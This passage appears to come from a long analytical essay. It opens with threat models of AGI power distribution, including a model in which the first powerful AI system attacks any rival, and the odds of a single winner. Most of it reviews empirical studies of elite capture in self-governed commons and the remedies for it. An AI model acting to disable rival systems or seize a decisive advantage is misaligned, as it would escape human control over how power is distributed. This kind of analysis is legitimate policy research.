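Several readers were unconvinced. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written on cooperation between AI systems, replied that ordinary self-interest explains the honesty box, because thieves in a small town risk serious damage to their reputation. He doubted that cached good habits would help much when the stakes were very high. Another reader argued that a world with many powerful AI systems would last only until one of them could stop the others.

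How soon that happens depends on timing, according to a model by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein. They suppose that the first powerful AI system will attack any potential rival, and that the second will try to prepare a defence. If A is the time needed for an attack, D the time needed for a defence and L the second system's delay in getting started, the first system wins outright when

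A < L + D

Suppose the second system is 60 days behind, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3. Even allowing for a few days' error in each figure, a single winner is almost certain. If the second system is only 15 days behind and an attack takes 30 days, the chance of a single winner falls to about 0.3 per cent. A plural order therefore requires a close race and slow attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that attacks will often be quicker than defences, which would make the plural order they prefer less likely.

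Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many AI systems to one because they think humanity would be safer. If each system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, there is a 10 per cent chance that a single system would share them. If there were very many systems, about a tenth would share them, and humans could gain influence by forming coalitions with that tenth, as small states do with other states. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that constant warfare among the systems could cancel this advantage. The argument also assumes that the tenth sharing human values would have some influence. If the other 90 per cent could agree among themselves, the minority might get nothing, like the voters outside Moe's majority.

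Other writers hope that AI will make agreements much easier to reach and monitor. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind has called this "Coasean bargaining at scale", after the economist Ronald Coase. Many deals that would benefit everyone never happen because it takes too much time and money to find the other parties, negotiate and check that they keep their word. If everyone had a capable AI representative and reliable ways to verify promises, large coalitions could agree to pay for common defences and to oppose any attacker.

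Easier bargaining does not make the parties equal. Its supporters accept that people who start with more will gain more, but think the poor may not mind if everyone's wealth grows fast enough. If Alice has 2 units, Bob has 1 and both double their holdings every year, Bob always has what Alice had a year earlier. This example assumes that their wealth grows at the same rate. It is also less reassuring when they want the same thing, because Alice can always outbid Bob. Supporters also agree that the arrangement fails if someone gains a decisive strategic advantage.

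People who worry about concentrated power may favour several centres of power even if they are unsure that a plural order would last. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* argues, with great uncertainty, that merging Western AGI projects into one would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

### Ostrom's principles applied to AI

Researchers have begun to use Ostrom's work in discussions of AI. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies her design principles to what it describes as existing collective governance, so it is mainly about how people share AI resources now. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose a polycentric system of checks and balances among people, the state, businesses and AI systems, which they treat as a fourth kind of social actor. They limit the proposal to liberal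 democracies with market economies, because it needs institutions that can already distribute power. Rival states after AGI would have no such institutions above them.

*From Firms to Computation* (2025) comes closer to a general theory. It interprets Ostrom's principles through the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes a trait. If the trait is restraint, and members pass it on unchanged, the equation says that

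(average success) × (change in average restraint) = Cov(group success, group restraint) + average of Cov(member success, member restraint)

The first term on the right is positive when groups with more restraint do better than those with less. The second is usually negative, because members who hold back lose out to others in their group who don't. On this reading, Ostrom's principles help cooperation by weakening harmful competition within groups.

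The equation suggests that worldwide restraint would be difficult. If all the AGI powers belong to one group, there are no other groups to outperform, so the first term is zero. Restraint can then spread only if members who break the rules do worse than those who keep them, and this must hold even for the strongest member.

A few writers have addressed elite capture directly. *Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture* describes a hypothetical society that caps how much compute anyone may hold. The advantage then goes to those with better data, more efficient algorithms or control of the machines, and most dangerously to those with influence over the people who write the rules. In a comment published by the Cosmos Institute, a reader warns that without the close relationships and shared risks of Ostrom's commons, nested institutions could become "another architecture for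 capture". The reader argues that people inside those institutions can resist a powerful actor only if they can survive refusing it.

These are arguments rather than measurements. None of the works tests whether findings about elites in villages, forests and irrigation systems also hold for AGI powers trying to restrain one another, so applying them to AGI remains an inference.

### When the strongest party breaks the rules

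The arrangements compare as follows. The last column assumes that the strongest party breaks the rules, or that the enforcer itself does.

| Arrangement | Who makes the rules | Who detects a breach | Who punishes it | What a weak party can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single enforcer | Its founders, or the victor in a war | AI systems that watch every country | The same systems | Appeal to the founding terms, with no force behind the appeal |
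| Treaty enforced by AI | States that still have force to bargain with | A jointly trusted AI system | The same system | Rely on the system to act against its strongest sponsor |
| Mutual deterrence | Each capable state, for itself | Spies | Any state able to sabotage the project | Ask a capable state to act |
| Pooled compute | Member states and the pooling body | The body and national overseers | The body, a large minority of members, or an armed state | Vote with others to use the off-switches |
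| Plural bargaining | The parties to each agreement | Shared verification tools | Coalitions of the other parties | Join a coalition, if defence is cheap enough |

The case for many centres depends heavily on how often they could stop a breach before it did permanent damage. Suppose a single enforcer has a 1 per cent chance each year of abusing its position irreversibly. Its chance of getting through a century without doing so is about 37 per cent. Suppose instead that there are ten independent powers, each with a 1 per cent chance each year of breaking the rules. At least one breach in a century would be almost certain, but the other nine powers could respond each time. If they stopped nine breaches in ten, the world would be about as safe as under the single enforcer. If they stopped 99 in 100, the chance of getting through the century without permanent damage would be about 90 per cent.

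That calculation treats the ten powers as equals. If one is much stronger, the other nine are least likely to stop its breaches. If they can stop all breaches but those, the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the same as under the single enforcer.

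## How often elites capture self-governed resources, and at what cost

The case for many centres of power depended on how often the strongest member breaks the rules and how much damage that does. Both figures are guesses for AGI powers. Researchers have tried to measure a similar problem in villages by estimating how often local elites take benefits meant for everyone and how much the others lose.

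In the Italian Alps, self-governing villages took away women's right to inherit a place in the commons in almost every place where a rule survives on record. In Indonesia, capture by village officials reduced the good that four welfare programmes could have done by only about half a percentage point. Both findings are probably right despite the apparent contradiction, because the studies measured different things and the Indonesian officials had much less to take.

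### Cheap timber in Nepal's Terai

Nepal has handed much of its forest to user groups. The local households in each group share what their forest produces and elect a committee to manage it. The policy drew on experience in the Middle Hills. Iversen, Chhetry and colleagues used case studies to argue in *High value forests, hidden economies and elite capture* (2006) that the policy overlooked how much conflict there would be in the Terai, the plains along the Indian border.

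One difference is the value of the trees. *Can Timber Rents Better Contribute to Poverty Alleviation Through Community Forestry* explains that Terai forests are rich in sal, sissoo and khair, which sell for high prices and grow relatively fast, and that both the forests and the markets are fairly easy to reach.

When a group sells timber to its members for less than it is worth, the buyers receive a hidden gain. In a hypothetical group of 200 households, members cut 1,000 logs a year. A log sells for 100 in town, but members pay the group 20, so buyers gain 80 per log, or 80,000 a year in total. If ten committee families buy 600 of the logs, they gain 4,800 each, while the other 190 households gain an average of about 168. Households that cannot afford a log, or have nothing to build, gain nothing.

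The group's accounts show sales of 20,000 and no missing money, so an auditor looking for theft won't find any. The committee can defend the low price as a kindness to the poor. But a committee seat is worth thousands a year, so richer families have good reason to compete for one. If a log in the hills sells for only 25, the same purchases bring a committee family just 300, which may not be worth the time spent in meetings.

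This explains why a policy that worked tolerably in the hills could go wrong in the plains. It also implies that capture should increase with the gap between the group's price and the market price, which researchers could test. The case studies are much weaker evidence of how common capture is, because they come from the part of Nepal where the theory predicts most of it.

### Who inherited the Alpine commons

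Unlike Nepal's user groups, which governments and donors did much to create, the villages of Trentino, in the Italian Alps, organised themselves. *Gender Discrimination in Property Rights* (Casari and Lisciandra 2016) uses six centuries of documents to study their forests and pastures. The first village wrote a charter in 1202, and 301 of the region's 366 villages had one by 1801. The prince-bishop of Trento confirmed each charter, but the villagers voted on the rules, elected their own officials and fined offenders.

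Full members could live in the village, use the commons, vote in the assembly and pass their membership on to their children, but they could not sell it. Outsiders could gain access by marrying a member, and villages came to object to this. Casari and Lisciandra recorded villages' rules on who could inherit membership at four dates. The percentages below are shares of the land belonging to villages whose rule is known.

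| Year | Villages with a known rule | All children inherited | Daughters inherited only if they had no brothers | Only sons inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1348 | 25 | 63% | 9% | 24% |
| 1525 | 27 | 59% | 9% | 29% |
| 1630 | 59 | 0% | 43% | 55% |
| 1801 | 80 | 0% | 2% | 97% |

In the remaining few per cent, a single child inherited, usually a son. By 1801, 75 of the 80 villages let only sons inherit, and none treated sons and daughters alike. Casari and Lisciandra found only one exception to this trend, the small village of Piazzo.

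Marriage to outsiders could dilute each family's share of the villages' commons. If every family has a son and a daughter, and all of them marry outsiders and stay, the number of families doubles in a generation and each family's share halves. In 1583 the governor of the Fiemme Valley complained that outsiders were marrying local women "with the sole purpose of acquiring membership rights". Villages with more common land per head had more to protect and were more likely to write inheritance rules. One standard deviation of extra common wealth raised the chance by about 13 percentage points.

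Overcrowding explains why the villages closed their commons to outsiders, but not why women bore the loss, since a rule that let only daughters inherit would have kept out just as many people. The assemblies consisted of male heads of families, apart from some widows, and every elected official was a man. Casari and Lisciandra consider this male control the immediate cause. They add that inheritance through women is uncommon worldwide and that men did most of the heavy timber work, so men might have kept the advantage even if more women had been able to vote.

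Membership benefited everyone in a household, so a woman who married another member lost little. The losses fell on women who married outsiders, daughters without brothers, and men from poorer villages who could no longer marry in. In 1777, the village of Fondo decided that if a member had only daughters, the youngest could use the commons until she died, after which her heirs would count as foreigners.

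Of the 290 villages whose charters Casari and Lisciandra could read, 210 left no known inheritance rule. Villagers tended to write down only what they had quarrelled over, so some of the 210 may have kept an older, more equal custom without recording it because few outsiders came. We therefore can't say that 94 per cent of Trentino's commons excluded women. The earlier custom is also uncertain, because the oldest description of equal inheritance is the 1583 letter that announced its end in Fiemme.

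This is still a serious problem for the more optimistic view of self-governance. The commons lasted for centuries under rules the villagers made and enforced themselves, much as Ostrom recommended, but those rules steadily favoured the people who could vote on them. Lisciandra and Casari, in *Institutional Change in Property Rights*, later modelled how such a rule starts in one place, spreads by contagion and becomes locked in. Presumably, when one rich village closes, its suitors try the next one, and any village that reopens alone attracts them all. In the model, only intervention from above could restore equality.

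### Capture that cost little

Economists with better data have found capture that did much less harm. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, studied state welfare programmes in 400 Indonesian villages, using a sample of 3,998 households. They counted a household as elite if at least two people in the survey named someone in it as a leader or a leader's relative. They compared elite households with others that consumed about the same amount, because a leader's relative may get a poverty benefit simply for being poor.

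The families of formal leaders (those holding government posts) were more likely than equally poor neighbours to receive three of the four benefits. The families of informal leaders, such as teachers and clerics, were 6 to 7 percentage points less likely than their neighbours to receive the same three.

Alatas and colleagues also estimated how much welfare each programme produced. In the table below, 100 per cent is the gain from giving every benefit to the households that consumed least.

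| Programme | Advantage of formal leaders' families, in percentage points | Gain actually achieved | Gain without that advantage | Gain with an accurate means test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments, 2008 | 4.7 | 60.2% | 61.0% | 77.3% |
| Health insurance | 8.2 | 61.8% | 62.9% | 78.4% |
| Subsidised rice | 3.2 | 88.3% | 88.7% | 94.9% |
| Cash with school and health conditions, 2011 | None found | 26.4% | 26.2% | 41.4% |

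Ending capture by formal leaders would have added 0.54 percentage points on average, while better data on who was poor would have added more than 20 times as much.

The cost was small mainly because the leaders were not much richer than anyone else. Alatas and colleagues give a rough formula for how far capture raises the average consumption of the people who receive a benefit:

(elite share of population) × (relative increase in their chance of a benefit) × (how much richer they are)

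For health insurance this is 0.15 × (0.08 / 0.42) × 0.09, or about 0.3 per cent. Because the elite are only 9 per cent richer than their neighbours, a benefit that goes to the headman's cousin does almost as much good as one that goes to a neighbour. If the elite were three times as rich as their neighbours, the last figure would be 2 instead of 0.09, and the same amount of favouritism would raise the average by nearly 6 per cent. We therefore can't infer much about villages with large landlords from this result.

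In half of the villages, a meeting chose who would get the 2011 payments, and Alatas and colleagues randomly decided whether the hamlet head should invite only five to eight local leaders or the whole community. Leaders' families did no better when only leaders were invited. They may have done slightly worse, but the estimate is imprecise. This is unusually good evidence that elites can control a decision without capturing the benefits. However, the payments were for the very poorest, and leaders' relatives would have had trouble passing as poor enough to qualify.

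Aniruddha Dasgupta and Victoria Beard, whose terms Lucas used in Sumatra, had already found something similar in case studies of an urban anti-poverty project, published as *Community Driven Development, Collective Action and Elite Capture in Indonesia* (2007). Benefits still reached the poor where elites controlled the project, and less was set aside for the poor where power was spread most evenly. One plausible reason is that residents who are neither rich nor poor can outvote the poorest and spend the money on themselves. Dasgupta and Beard also found that communities were able to correct capture when elites and others both took part in democratic self-government.

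None of this research concerns a commons. The central government supplied the money and set the size of each Indonesian benefit, so a favoured family could get only one health card, whereas the owner of a large pump can take many times her neighbours' share of the water. Alatas and colleagues also recorded whether a household received a benefit but not how much of it arrived, so their measure would largely miss the headman in Lucas's study who overcharged for rice and kept a cut of project budgets. An earlier version of their paper (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues 2013) reported that formal leaders gained their advantage when officials handed out the benefits, not when they drew up the lists, so an honest list did not guarantee that benefits were handed out fairly.

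### Average gains from community forests

Much larger samples from Nepal's forests give more encouraging results than the Terai cases. *Reductions in deforestation and poverty from decentralized forest management in Nepal* (Oldekop, Sims and colleagues, 2019) used nearly complete information on the country's more than 18,000 community forests. It compared subdistricts that had community forests with similar ones that did not, using satellite and census data to track forest cover and poverty from 2000 to 2012. Community management reduced deforestation by 37 per cent and poverty by 4.3 per cent in relative terms, according to the University of Michigan's *Community forest management reduces both deforestation and poverty in Nepal*.

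If elites had taken everything, we would not expect poverty to fall at all. But a subdistrict average does not show who gained. In a subdistrict with 400 poor households, a fall of 4.3 per cent leaves 383. That could mean that 17 households escaped poverty and nobody else was affected, or that 67 escaped and 50 others fell into it. It could also mean that 17 escaped while some of the remaining 383 became poorer because the committee closed the forest where they had collected firewood. These possibilities have very different implications for elite capture.

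The comparison may also overstate the effect of user groups, because Oldekop and colleagues could match subdistricts only on the social and physical features they could measure. Villages that were already good at working together may have formed groups sooner, and might have done well without them. Economic Development & Institutions' *Community Forestry Management Mechanisms behind a success story in Nepal* (2021) cites research by Randall Bluffstone and colleagues, who found that forests managed by formal user groups did not store more carbon than forests that communities managed informally. So part of the benefit may come from community management of any kind, formal or informal.

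*A global analysis of the social and environmental outcomes of community forests* (Hajjar, Oldekop and colleagues, first published online in 2020) covers 643 cases from 51 countries. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Communities often lose out when local forest management is formalized, shows study* (2020), incomes improved in 68 per cent of cases and the environment in 56 per cent, but people gained rights to the forest in only 34 per cent. Of the 122 cases with information on all three outcomes, 18 per cent had good results on all of them.

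That last figure is not as bad as it sounds, because if the three outcomes were unrelated, we would expect all three to be good in about 13 per cent of cases (0.68 × 0.56 × 0.34). This estimate is rough because the percentages come from different sets of cases. Rights fared worst of the three, but improving one outcome does not generally seem to have worsened the others. LandLinks, a website on land rights from the US aid agency USAID, notes that most cases with data on both income and the environment showed gains in both.

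Governments, as well as local elites, can take away villagers' rights. When a government formalises community management, it may ban forest uses that it had previously overlooked, and the ban can apply to the whole village. Mongabay's *Community tropical forest management linked to social environmental benefits* (2023) describes later research in *Nature Climate Change* that also found good social and environmental results under community management. The study's lead author cautioned that formal rights are only a start, because people may not receive them in practice or be able to use them.

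### Outside projects and home-grown commons

Most of this evidence comes from programmes that a government or donor set up. In *Localizing Development* (2013), a World Bank review of nearly 500 studies, Ghazala Mansuri and Vijayendra Rao call participation in such programmes "induced", in contrast to "organic" participation, which people organise for themselves. Ostrom's theory was mainly about the organic kind.

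Mansuri and Rao's review found that participants in local civic activities tend to be richer, better educated and better connected than non-participants, and are more often male. Capture tended to be greater in poor or remote communities and in those with low literacy or deep divisions of caste, race or gender. The review is good evidence that capture is a regular hazard of participatory projects. It does not give the proportion of communities where capture happens, and the studies it covers differ too much for anyone to calculate one.

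There are reasons to expect more capture in induced projects. A headman who receives a grant can keep part of it without anyone else's cooperation, whereas a farmer at the head of an old canal needs her neighbours to help repair the dam. An outside project may also create new elites. *Linkages Between Participatory Natural Resource Management and Democratic Outcomes* (Stark, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), a review for USAID, describes people who gain office through a project and answer to the government but not to the villagers. Donors often favour educated men who speak the right language and already know how to deal with them.

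But outsiders can also insist on things a village would not choose. A donor may require seats for women or publish the accounts, and nobody could force either on the Trentino assemblies. Stark and colleagues found that most of the effective cases involved help from non-governmental organisations, though some communities succeeded without much outside contact. Committees that included members of marginalised groups agreed on rules that were better for poorer users.

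Comparing Trentino with Indonesia cannot settle the question, because the two differ in almost every other respect as well. A fair test would compare induced and self-founded groups that manage similar resources in the same region. Bluffstone's comparison in Nepal comes close, but it measured carbon and not how households divided the benefits. A fair test would also have to include self-founded groups that collapsed, which the canal studies left out.

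### Why the results differ

The studies would have missed different kinds of capture.

| Study | Place and sample | What it measured | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iversen and colleagues | Case studies in Nepal's west-central Terai | Hidden gains from valuable forests | How common capture is where timber is cheap |
| Casari and Lisciandra | 80 villages in Trentino, 1202–1801 | Who could inherit membership | Inequality among the men who remained members |
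| Alatas and colleagues | 3,998 households in 400 Indonesian villages | Whether leaders' families received benefits more often | Bribes, skimming and larger shares |
| Dasgupta and Beard | Case studies of one Indonesian project | Who controlled decisions and whether the poor benefited | How often control leads to capture elsewhere |
| Oldekop and colleagues | Subdistricts across Nepal | Average change in poverty and forest cover | Losses to some households where the average improved |
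| Hajjar and colleagues | 643 cases in 51 countries | Changes in income, environment and rights | How members divided the gains |

The places also differ in how much elites can gain. An Indonesian official could get a relative one additional, modest benefit, but where a forest group sells valuable timber cheaply, a committee member may be able to buy it repeatedly. Trentino's villages were most likely to regulate inheritance where each member's share of the commons was worth most. These comparisons suggest that capture gets worse when elites can gain more, although no single study has varied the potential gain while holding everything else constant.

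Researchers also hear about some cases more readily than others. Suppose elites have captured 200 out of 1,000 user groups. If a captured group has a 10 per cent chance of being studied, because villagers complain or a journalist visits, and other groups have a 2 per cent chance, the literature will contain 20 captured groups and 16 others. Capture will appear to affect 56 per cent of groups, when it actually affects 20 per cent. If donors choose the cases instead and prefer successes, so that the two chances are reversed, the literature will contain 4 captured groups and 80 others, and the apparent rate will be under 5 per cent.

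A case judged a success may also look different later. *Forest resources and local elite capture* (Perfect-Mrema, 2017) revisited a community forest in Tanzania that earlier evaluations had called a success, and found that networks of patronage and collusion had taken it over. Lucas's piped water scheme went from honest management to kickbacks in about a year. An evaluator who visits only once, soon after a project begins, is likely to miss capture that develops later.

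Many studies did not look for unequal results. Stark and colleagues searched for research published between 2005 and 2020 and found 151 relevant articles. Only 29 per cent, or about 44, explicitly focused on equity and empowerment for women and marginalised groups, and few of the 151 used methods designed to establish cause. Nunan, Menton and colleagues (2021), in *How does governance mediate links between ecosystem services and poverty alleviation?*, drew on 191 papers and found very little research that examined governance, the health of the resource and poverty together in detail. Forests accounted for 35 per cent of the literature they mapped and wetlands for 3 per cent, so any general estimate would be weighted towards forests.

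### Can anyone put a number on it?

Any estimate of how common capture is would depend heavily on the definition. In the Indonesian health insurance programme, formal leaders and their relatives were about 15 per cent of the population. Given their advantage of 8 percentage points, they would receive roughly 17 per cent of the insurance if they were otherwise like everyone else. That is capture if any unfair advantage counts, but falls far short of it if elites must take most of the benefit. The made-up timber group, where 5 per cent of households took 60 per cent of the gain, meets even the stricter definition.

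Elite capture appears in projects on several continents and in commons that villagers ran for centuries, so it is neither rare nor limited to foreign aid. But it is not inevitable. Elites in some Indonesian communities ran projects that served the poor, and poverty fell on average where Nepal's villagers managed forests. Capture probably does the most harm where the resource is valuable, one household can take many shares, and the elite are much richer than the people who go without, though the evidence for this is less direct.

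Even a rough estimate of how often elites capture commons that users founded themselves would be a guess. The best long record is from Trentino, but it covers one region and one kind of exclusion, and most of its villages left no known rule. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to list the commons in a region before they knew which were well run, include those that had collapsed, and record what each household put in and took out over several years. They would also need the market value of anything members bought from the group for less. The accounts in the Terai recorded only what members paid, so they didn't show the gains from buying below market value.

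## What reduces capture

Some villages have reduced capture after it took hold. People outside the elite might do this alone, by organising, voting or refusing to work, or they may need help from a court, government department or donor that the elite cannot overrule. Elinor Ostrom expected larger governments to correct local tyranny, but they can do so only if local elites have less influence over them than over the village.

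### Whether larger governments are harder to capture

James Madison made the classic argument that one group can dominate a small society more easily than a large one. He reasoned in *The Federalist* No. 10, published in 1787 to defend the proposed United States constitution, that a small society has few distinct interest groups, so one of them can easily form a majority and oppress the rest. A large republic has many more groups, and people who share an interest find it harder to act together. Madison worried mainly about majorities and expected ordinary voting to defeat a selfish minority. Later writers extended his argument to rich minorities, and it became common to assume that local governments protect the poor less well than national ones do.

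The economists Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee examine this assumption in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000), which models an election between two parties. Voters are poor, middle-income or rich. Informed voters in each class judge the parties partly by how each party's policies would affect them, while uninformed voters respond to campaign spending. A lobby of rich citizens gives the parties money in return for policies that favor the rich.

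Each party then chooses the policy that gives it the best chance of winning. The result is the same as if it were maximising a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. The weight on a poor person is the share of poor voters who are informed. The weight on a rich person is

a + L · x · G

where a is the share of rich voters who are informed, L is the share of the rich who pay into the lobby, x is the power of campaign money to win votes, and G is the party's chance of winning. The value of x rises with the number of uninformed voters. If every voter is informed, x is zero and everybody counts equally.

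Suppose a district is 60 per cent poor, 30 per cent middle-income and 10 per cent rich, and that 30 per cent of the poor, 60 per cent of the middle-income group and 90 per cent of the rich are informed. Then 55 per cent of all voters are uninformed, and for simplicity we set x at 0.55. If half of the rich pay into the lobby and the election is even, a rich person has a weight of about 1.04 and a poor person 0.3, a ratio of about three and a half to one. Most of this gap comes from unequal information, because the ratio would still be three to one without a lobby. If half of the uninformed poor voters became informed, the ratio with the lobby would fall to about one and a half to one.

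The model supports Madison's conclusion under some conditions. Voters may know more about national politics because the media cover it more closely, and the rich may find it harder to organise across a whole country. Either difference makes local governments easier to capture. Local capture is also worse if half the districts are safe for one party and half for the other. A lobby can then back a near-certain winner in each district, whereas the national contest is evenly balanced.

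Other conditions make local government less prone to capture than national government. If the same two parties compete everywhere, local swings in opinion can make a district's result harder to predict than the national one, so a lobby has less reason to pay for the locally dominant party's campaign. National parties can also move money to the districts where it wins the most votes, which are unequal and have many uninformed voters. This makes money more useful to a national party, so a lobby can buy influence over it more cheaply.

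If each extra dollar of campaign money wins fewer votes than the last, moving power from national to local government increases capture in the most unequal districts and reduces it in the most equal ones. Ostrom's remedy of appealing to the national government should therefore help most in a village dominated by a few landlords. In a fairly equal village, an appeal could give the decision to officials who are more easily influenced than the villagers.

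Bardhan and Mookherjee concluded that only evidence from particular settings could show which level of government was more prone to capture. They cited a study of a schooling programme in Bangladesh, which found that failures to reach the intended people were less severe at the local level. Their model assumes that parties compete at both levels and keep their promises, so it is little help in understanding a headman whom nobody can vote out.

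### Outside organisations

Forest research gives some support to both sides of this argument. In *Elite Capture Risk and Mitigation in Decentralized Forest Governance Regimes*, Persha and Andersson (2014) studied 174 community groups and 56 forests in four countries, with data from before and after governments decentralised control. They measured how unequally group members shared the forest harvest. Decentralisation was associated with more local rule-making, but also with a significantly higher risk that elites would capture the harvest. That risk grew with time after the reform.

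The increase in risk was substantially smaller where an outside organisation had helped to organise the local forest institution. The organisation may have insisted on fairer rules at the start, or it may have given members somebody to complain to years later. Only the second explanation would require the organisation to stay after the rules were written.

The study did not assign outside organisations to villages at random. The organisations may have preferred places that were easy to reach or had cooperative leaders, where there might have been less capture anyway. The study is still better evidence than a single success story because it covers a range of countries, and its finding about time fits the decline of the water scheme that Lucas studied in Sumatra.

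Outsiders can also help villagers monitor their leaders. U4, an anti-corruption resource centre, recommends that conservation projects publish their revenues, and notes that community monitoring can reduce the harm corruption does. Villagers who learn that the headman has stolen tourist fees still need someone who can make him return them, and U4 warns that such methods may work less well when corruption is rooted in higher-level politics or involves criminals.

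### A forest office in Himachal Pradesh

A stronger kind of outside help comes from an official who controls the resource. *Elite Capture and Forest Governance in India* (Rana 2014), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Illinois, examined the Paonta Sahib forest division in the northern Indian state of Himachal Pradesh. Every five years, villagers there could apply to buy timber from public forests at roughly a hundredth of the market price to build or repair a house. For years the head of the division had allotted the trees from his office, on the advice of his staff and local politicians. People with money, connections and time to visit the office did best.

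A new divisional officer took over in February 2004 and changed the procedure. His department set a rough limit on trees for each panchayat, an elected local government covering about five or six villages. The limit depended on population, the number of poor households and how many trees the forest could spare. Forest staff inspected applicants' houses, usually with a panchayat representative present. The officer then travelled to open village assemblies, read out the names of the applicants his staff had approved or rejected, and asked those present to choose among the approved applicants if there were too many.

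Rana compared the results in 38 panchayats over seven years, two of them after the reform.

| Households below the official poverty line | Mean trees per panchayat before | Mean trees per panchayat after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 26.66 | 19.55 |
| 20–40% | 13.40 | 14.13 |
| Over 40% | 4.53 | 10.66 |

Before the reform, the least poor panchayats received almost six times as many trees as the poorest, and afterwards they received less than twice as many. The poorest gained even though the division handed out fewer trees overall, about 620 a year, down from 740. The average for panchayats more than 30 kilometres from the office also rose, from 10.06 trees to 12.45.

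These averages do not show who received the timber within each panchayat. The extra trees in a poor panchayat could all have gone to the headman's relatives, although public inspections would have made that harder. Outside reviewers interviewed 325 applicants, and 88 per cent said the timber had gone to the right people. That is encouraging, but people may be reluctant to criticise a process that decides their next application.

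Rana, a forest officer, took part in the events he described, and he had no division that kept the old procedure to use as a comparison. Still, the new limits were designed to shift trees towards poorer places, and the timing and size of the change make it likely that they did.

Villagers gained information and a chance to object, but the officer kept the final decision. Most panchayats settled their lists in the assembly, and four drew names from a jar, but in eight the assembly failed to agree and the forest department chose. The next officer could presumably have gone back to deciding everything in his office. In 2007 the state's High Court stopped timber grants throughout Himachal Pradesh after applicants complained of misuse and large-scale irregularities, so the problem remained serious in the state as a whole, whatever Paonta Sahib had achieved.

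### Opposition with an income of its own

A reform that depends on one official ends when that official leaves, so Rana also looked for what he called autonomous counter-power, meaning people or groups able to keep challenging the elite after a project ends. He compared three places in Himachal Pradesh where outside programmes had tried to help poor or low-status villagers.

In Bandipur, a women's group made goods from palm leaves. The forest department let them use ten hectares of forest land near their homes and workplace, and settled matters with its other users. The group earned an income and met regularly to work. Its members later used the press to expose corruption in one of the department's schemes and forced the scheme to close. Kusala Devi also won a seat on the panchayat against the dominant family's wishes, a victory for the group's Dalit members, who belong to castes at the bottom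 of the traditional hierarchy.

In Khaira, secure access to irrigation gave poor households a similar base. They challenged the local government over misused public money, and the government quickly completed the faulty work.

Padampur had much the same outside support but a different result. Women there grew and protected bhabbar, a grass used for rope, but the rope-making machines failed, the women had no shared place to work, and elites ended up with the grass. A proposed milk cooperative failed because elites controlled the local milk trade and the poor producers could not risk a dispute. Milk spoils within a day or so, so it is hard to withhold from a powerful buyer. Work to improve fodder then mainly raised elites' incomes.

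In the terms of the earlier bargaining examples, the palm leaves raised the women's fallback payoff. The women could risk offending the dominant family because they no longer relied on it for a living, whereas a milk producer in Padampur could lose her whole income by opposing the buyers.

Rana concluded that counter-power requires public action in favour of the disadvantaged, a setting where they can act together, and rights to use a shared resource. He acknowledged that Padampur had all of these on paper, so they are not sufficient. With only three cases, it is hard to know whether the machines, the missing workplace or the elites' control of trade explains the difference in outcomes. The women's independence in Bandipur was also incomplete, because the forest department, whose corruption they were exposing, could withdraw its permission to use the land at any time.

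How local elites choose to act may matter more than any of these remedies. *Curse or Blessing?* compares two villages in India's Shiwalik hills that had different results under joint forest management. It attributes the difference largely to the role that local elites chose to play, and finds that institutional reform could not explain it. If this is right, a remedy that appears to work may have succeeded because local elites cooperated.

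Elite capture can decline after it takes hold, as Saito-Jensen and colleagues (2010) described in Mohammed Nagar, a village in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The decline alone does not identify a remedy. Capture can fall because poorer villagers organise or officials step in, but also because the forest has nothing left worth taking. To separate these explanations, researchers have to date each change and compare it with changes in who benefits.

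### Reserved seats for women

A government can give excluded people places in the group that decides, instead of waiting for them to organise. *Progressive gender quotas can make climate policy better* discusses an experiment by Nathan Cook, Tara Grillos and Krister Andersson, who also worked on the study of 56 forests. They ran a game with 440 forest users in 31 villages in Indonesia, Peru and Tanzania.

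The players formed 55 groups of eight and decided in each round how many trees to cut from an imaginary shared forest. In rounds 9 to 16, an outside body offered each group a payment for cutting none and checked compliance imperfectly. The players elected a leader every round, who decided how to divide the payment. The researchers randomly assigned 28 of the groups to a rule that at least half the members be women. The other 27 had no such rule and were about a third women on average.

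The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and close to 1 when one person gets everything. It averaged about 0.08 in the ordinary groups and 0.03 in those with a quota. In a group of eight, where an equal share is 12.5 per cent, the coefficient would be 0.08 if the leader kept about 21 per cent of the payment and split the rest evenly, and 0.03 if the leader kept about 16 per cent. The quota more than halved inequality, but inequality was low even without it because most leaders divided the payment equally.

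The payment also led the quota groups to reduce their cutting more than the other groups did, by 51 per cent compared with 39 per cent. This difference is less impressive than it sounds, because the quota groups had been cutting more to begin with. They cut about 29.5 trees a round before the payment and 14.3 during it, while the other groups cut about 24.6 and then 15.1. The initial gap may have been chance, since it was not statistically significant in a second analysis. Either way, the quota groups did not end up with a much healthier forest.

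Women led the quota groups more often, but the researchers found no evidence that this explained the more equal payments. The group's overall make-up seems to have mattered more. Women also did a much larger share of the talking in the quota groups and may have influenced the leader that way.

Random assignment makes this stronger causal evidence than any of the forest studies above. But each leader faced another election in the next round, and no participant owed the leader money outside the game. In real forest groups, as Agarwal found, senior men may ignore the women who speak. The experimenters could impose a quota because they ran the game, but in a real village the men who would lose seats may control the membership rules, as they did in Trentino. Nepal avoided this difficulty in 2009 by stipulating that women should hold at least half the seats on community forest committees.

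### Paying in instalments

A funder has a different kind of leverage because it can stop paying. Jean-Philippe Platteau's *Monitoring Elite Capture in Community-Driven Development* (2004) models a funder that releases aid in stages and makes later payments depend on whether earlier ones reached the intended people. A leader who expects more money then has a reason to pass the first instalment on to them.

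Suppose a funder makes two payments of 50 each. The leader is entitled to keep a fifth of each payment but could take four fifths. He will take four fifths of the second, because no later payment depends on his honesty. If he takes only his fifth of the first, he gets 10 and then 40. If he takes four fifths of the first, he gets 40, and then another 40 only if nobody catches him. On average, he makes at least as much by being honest with the first payment if the chance of detection is at least 75 per cent.

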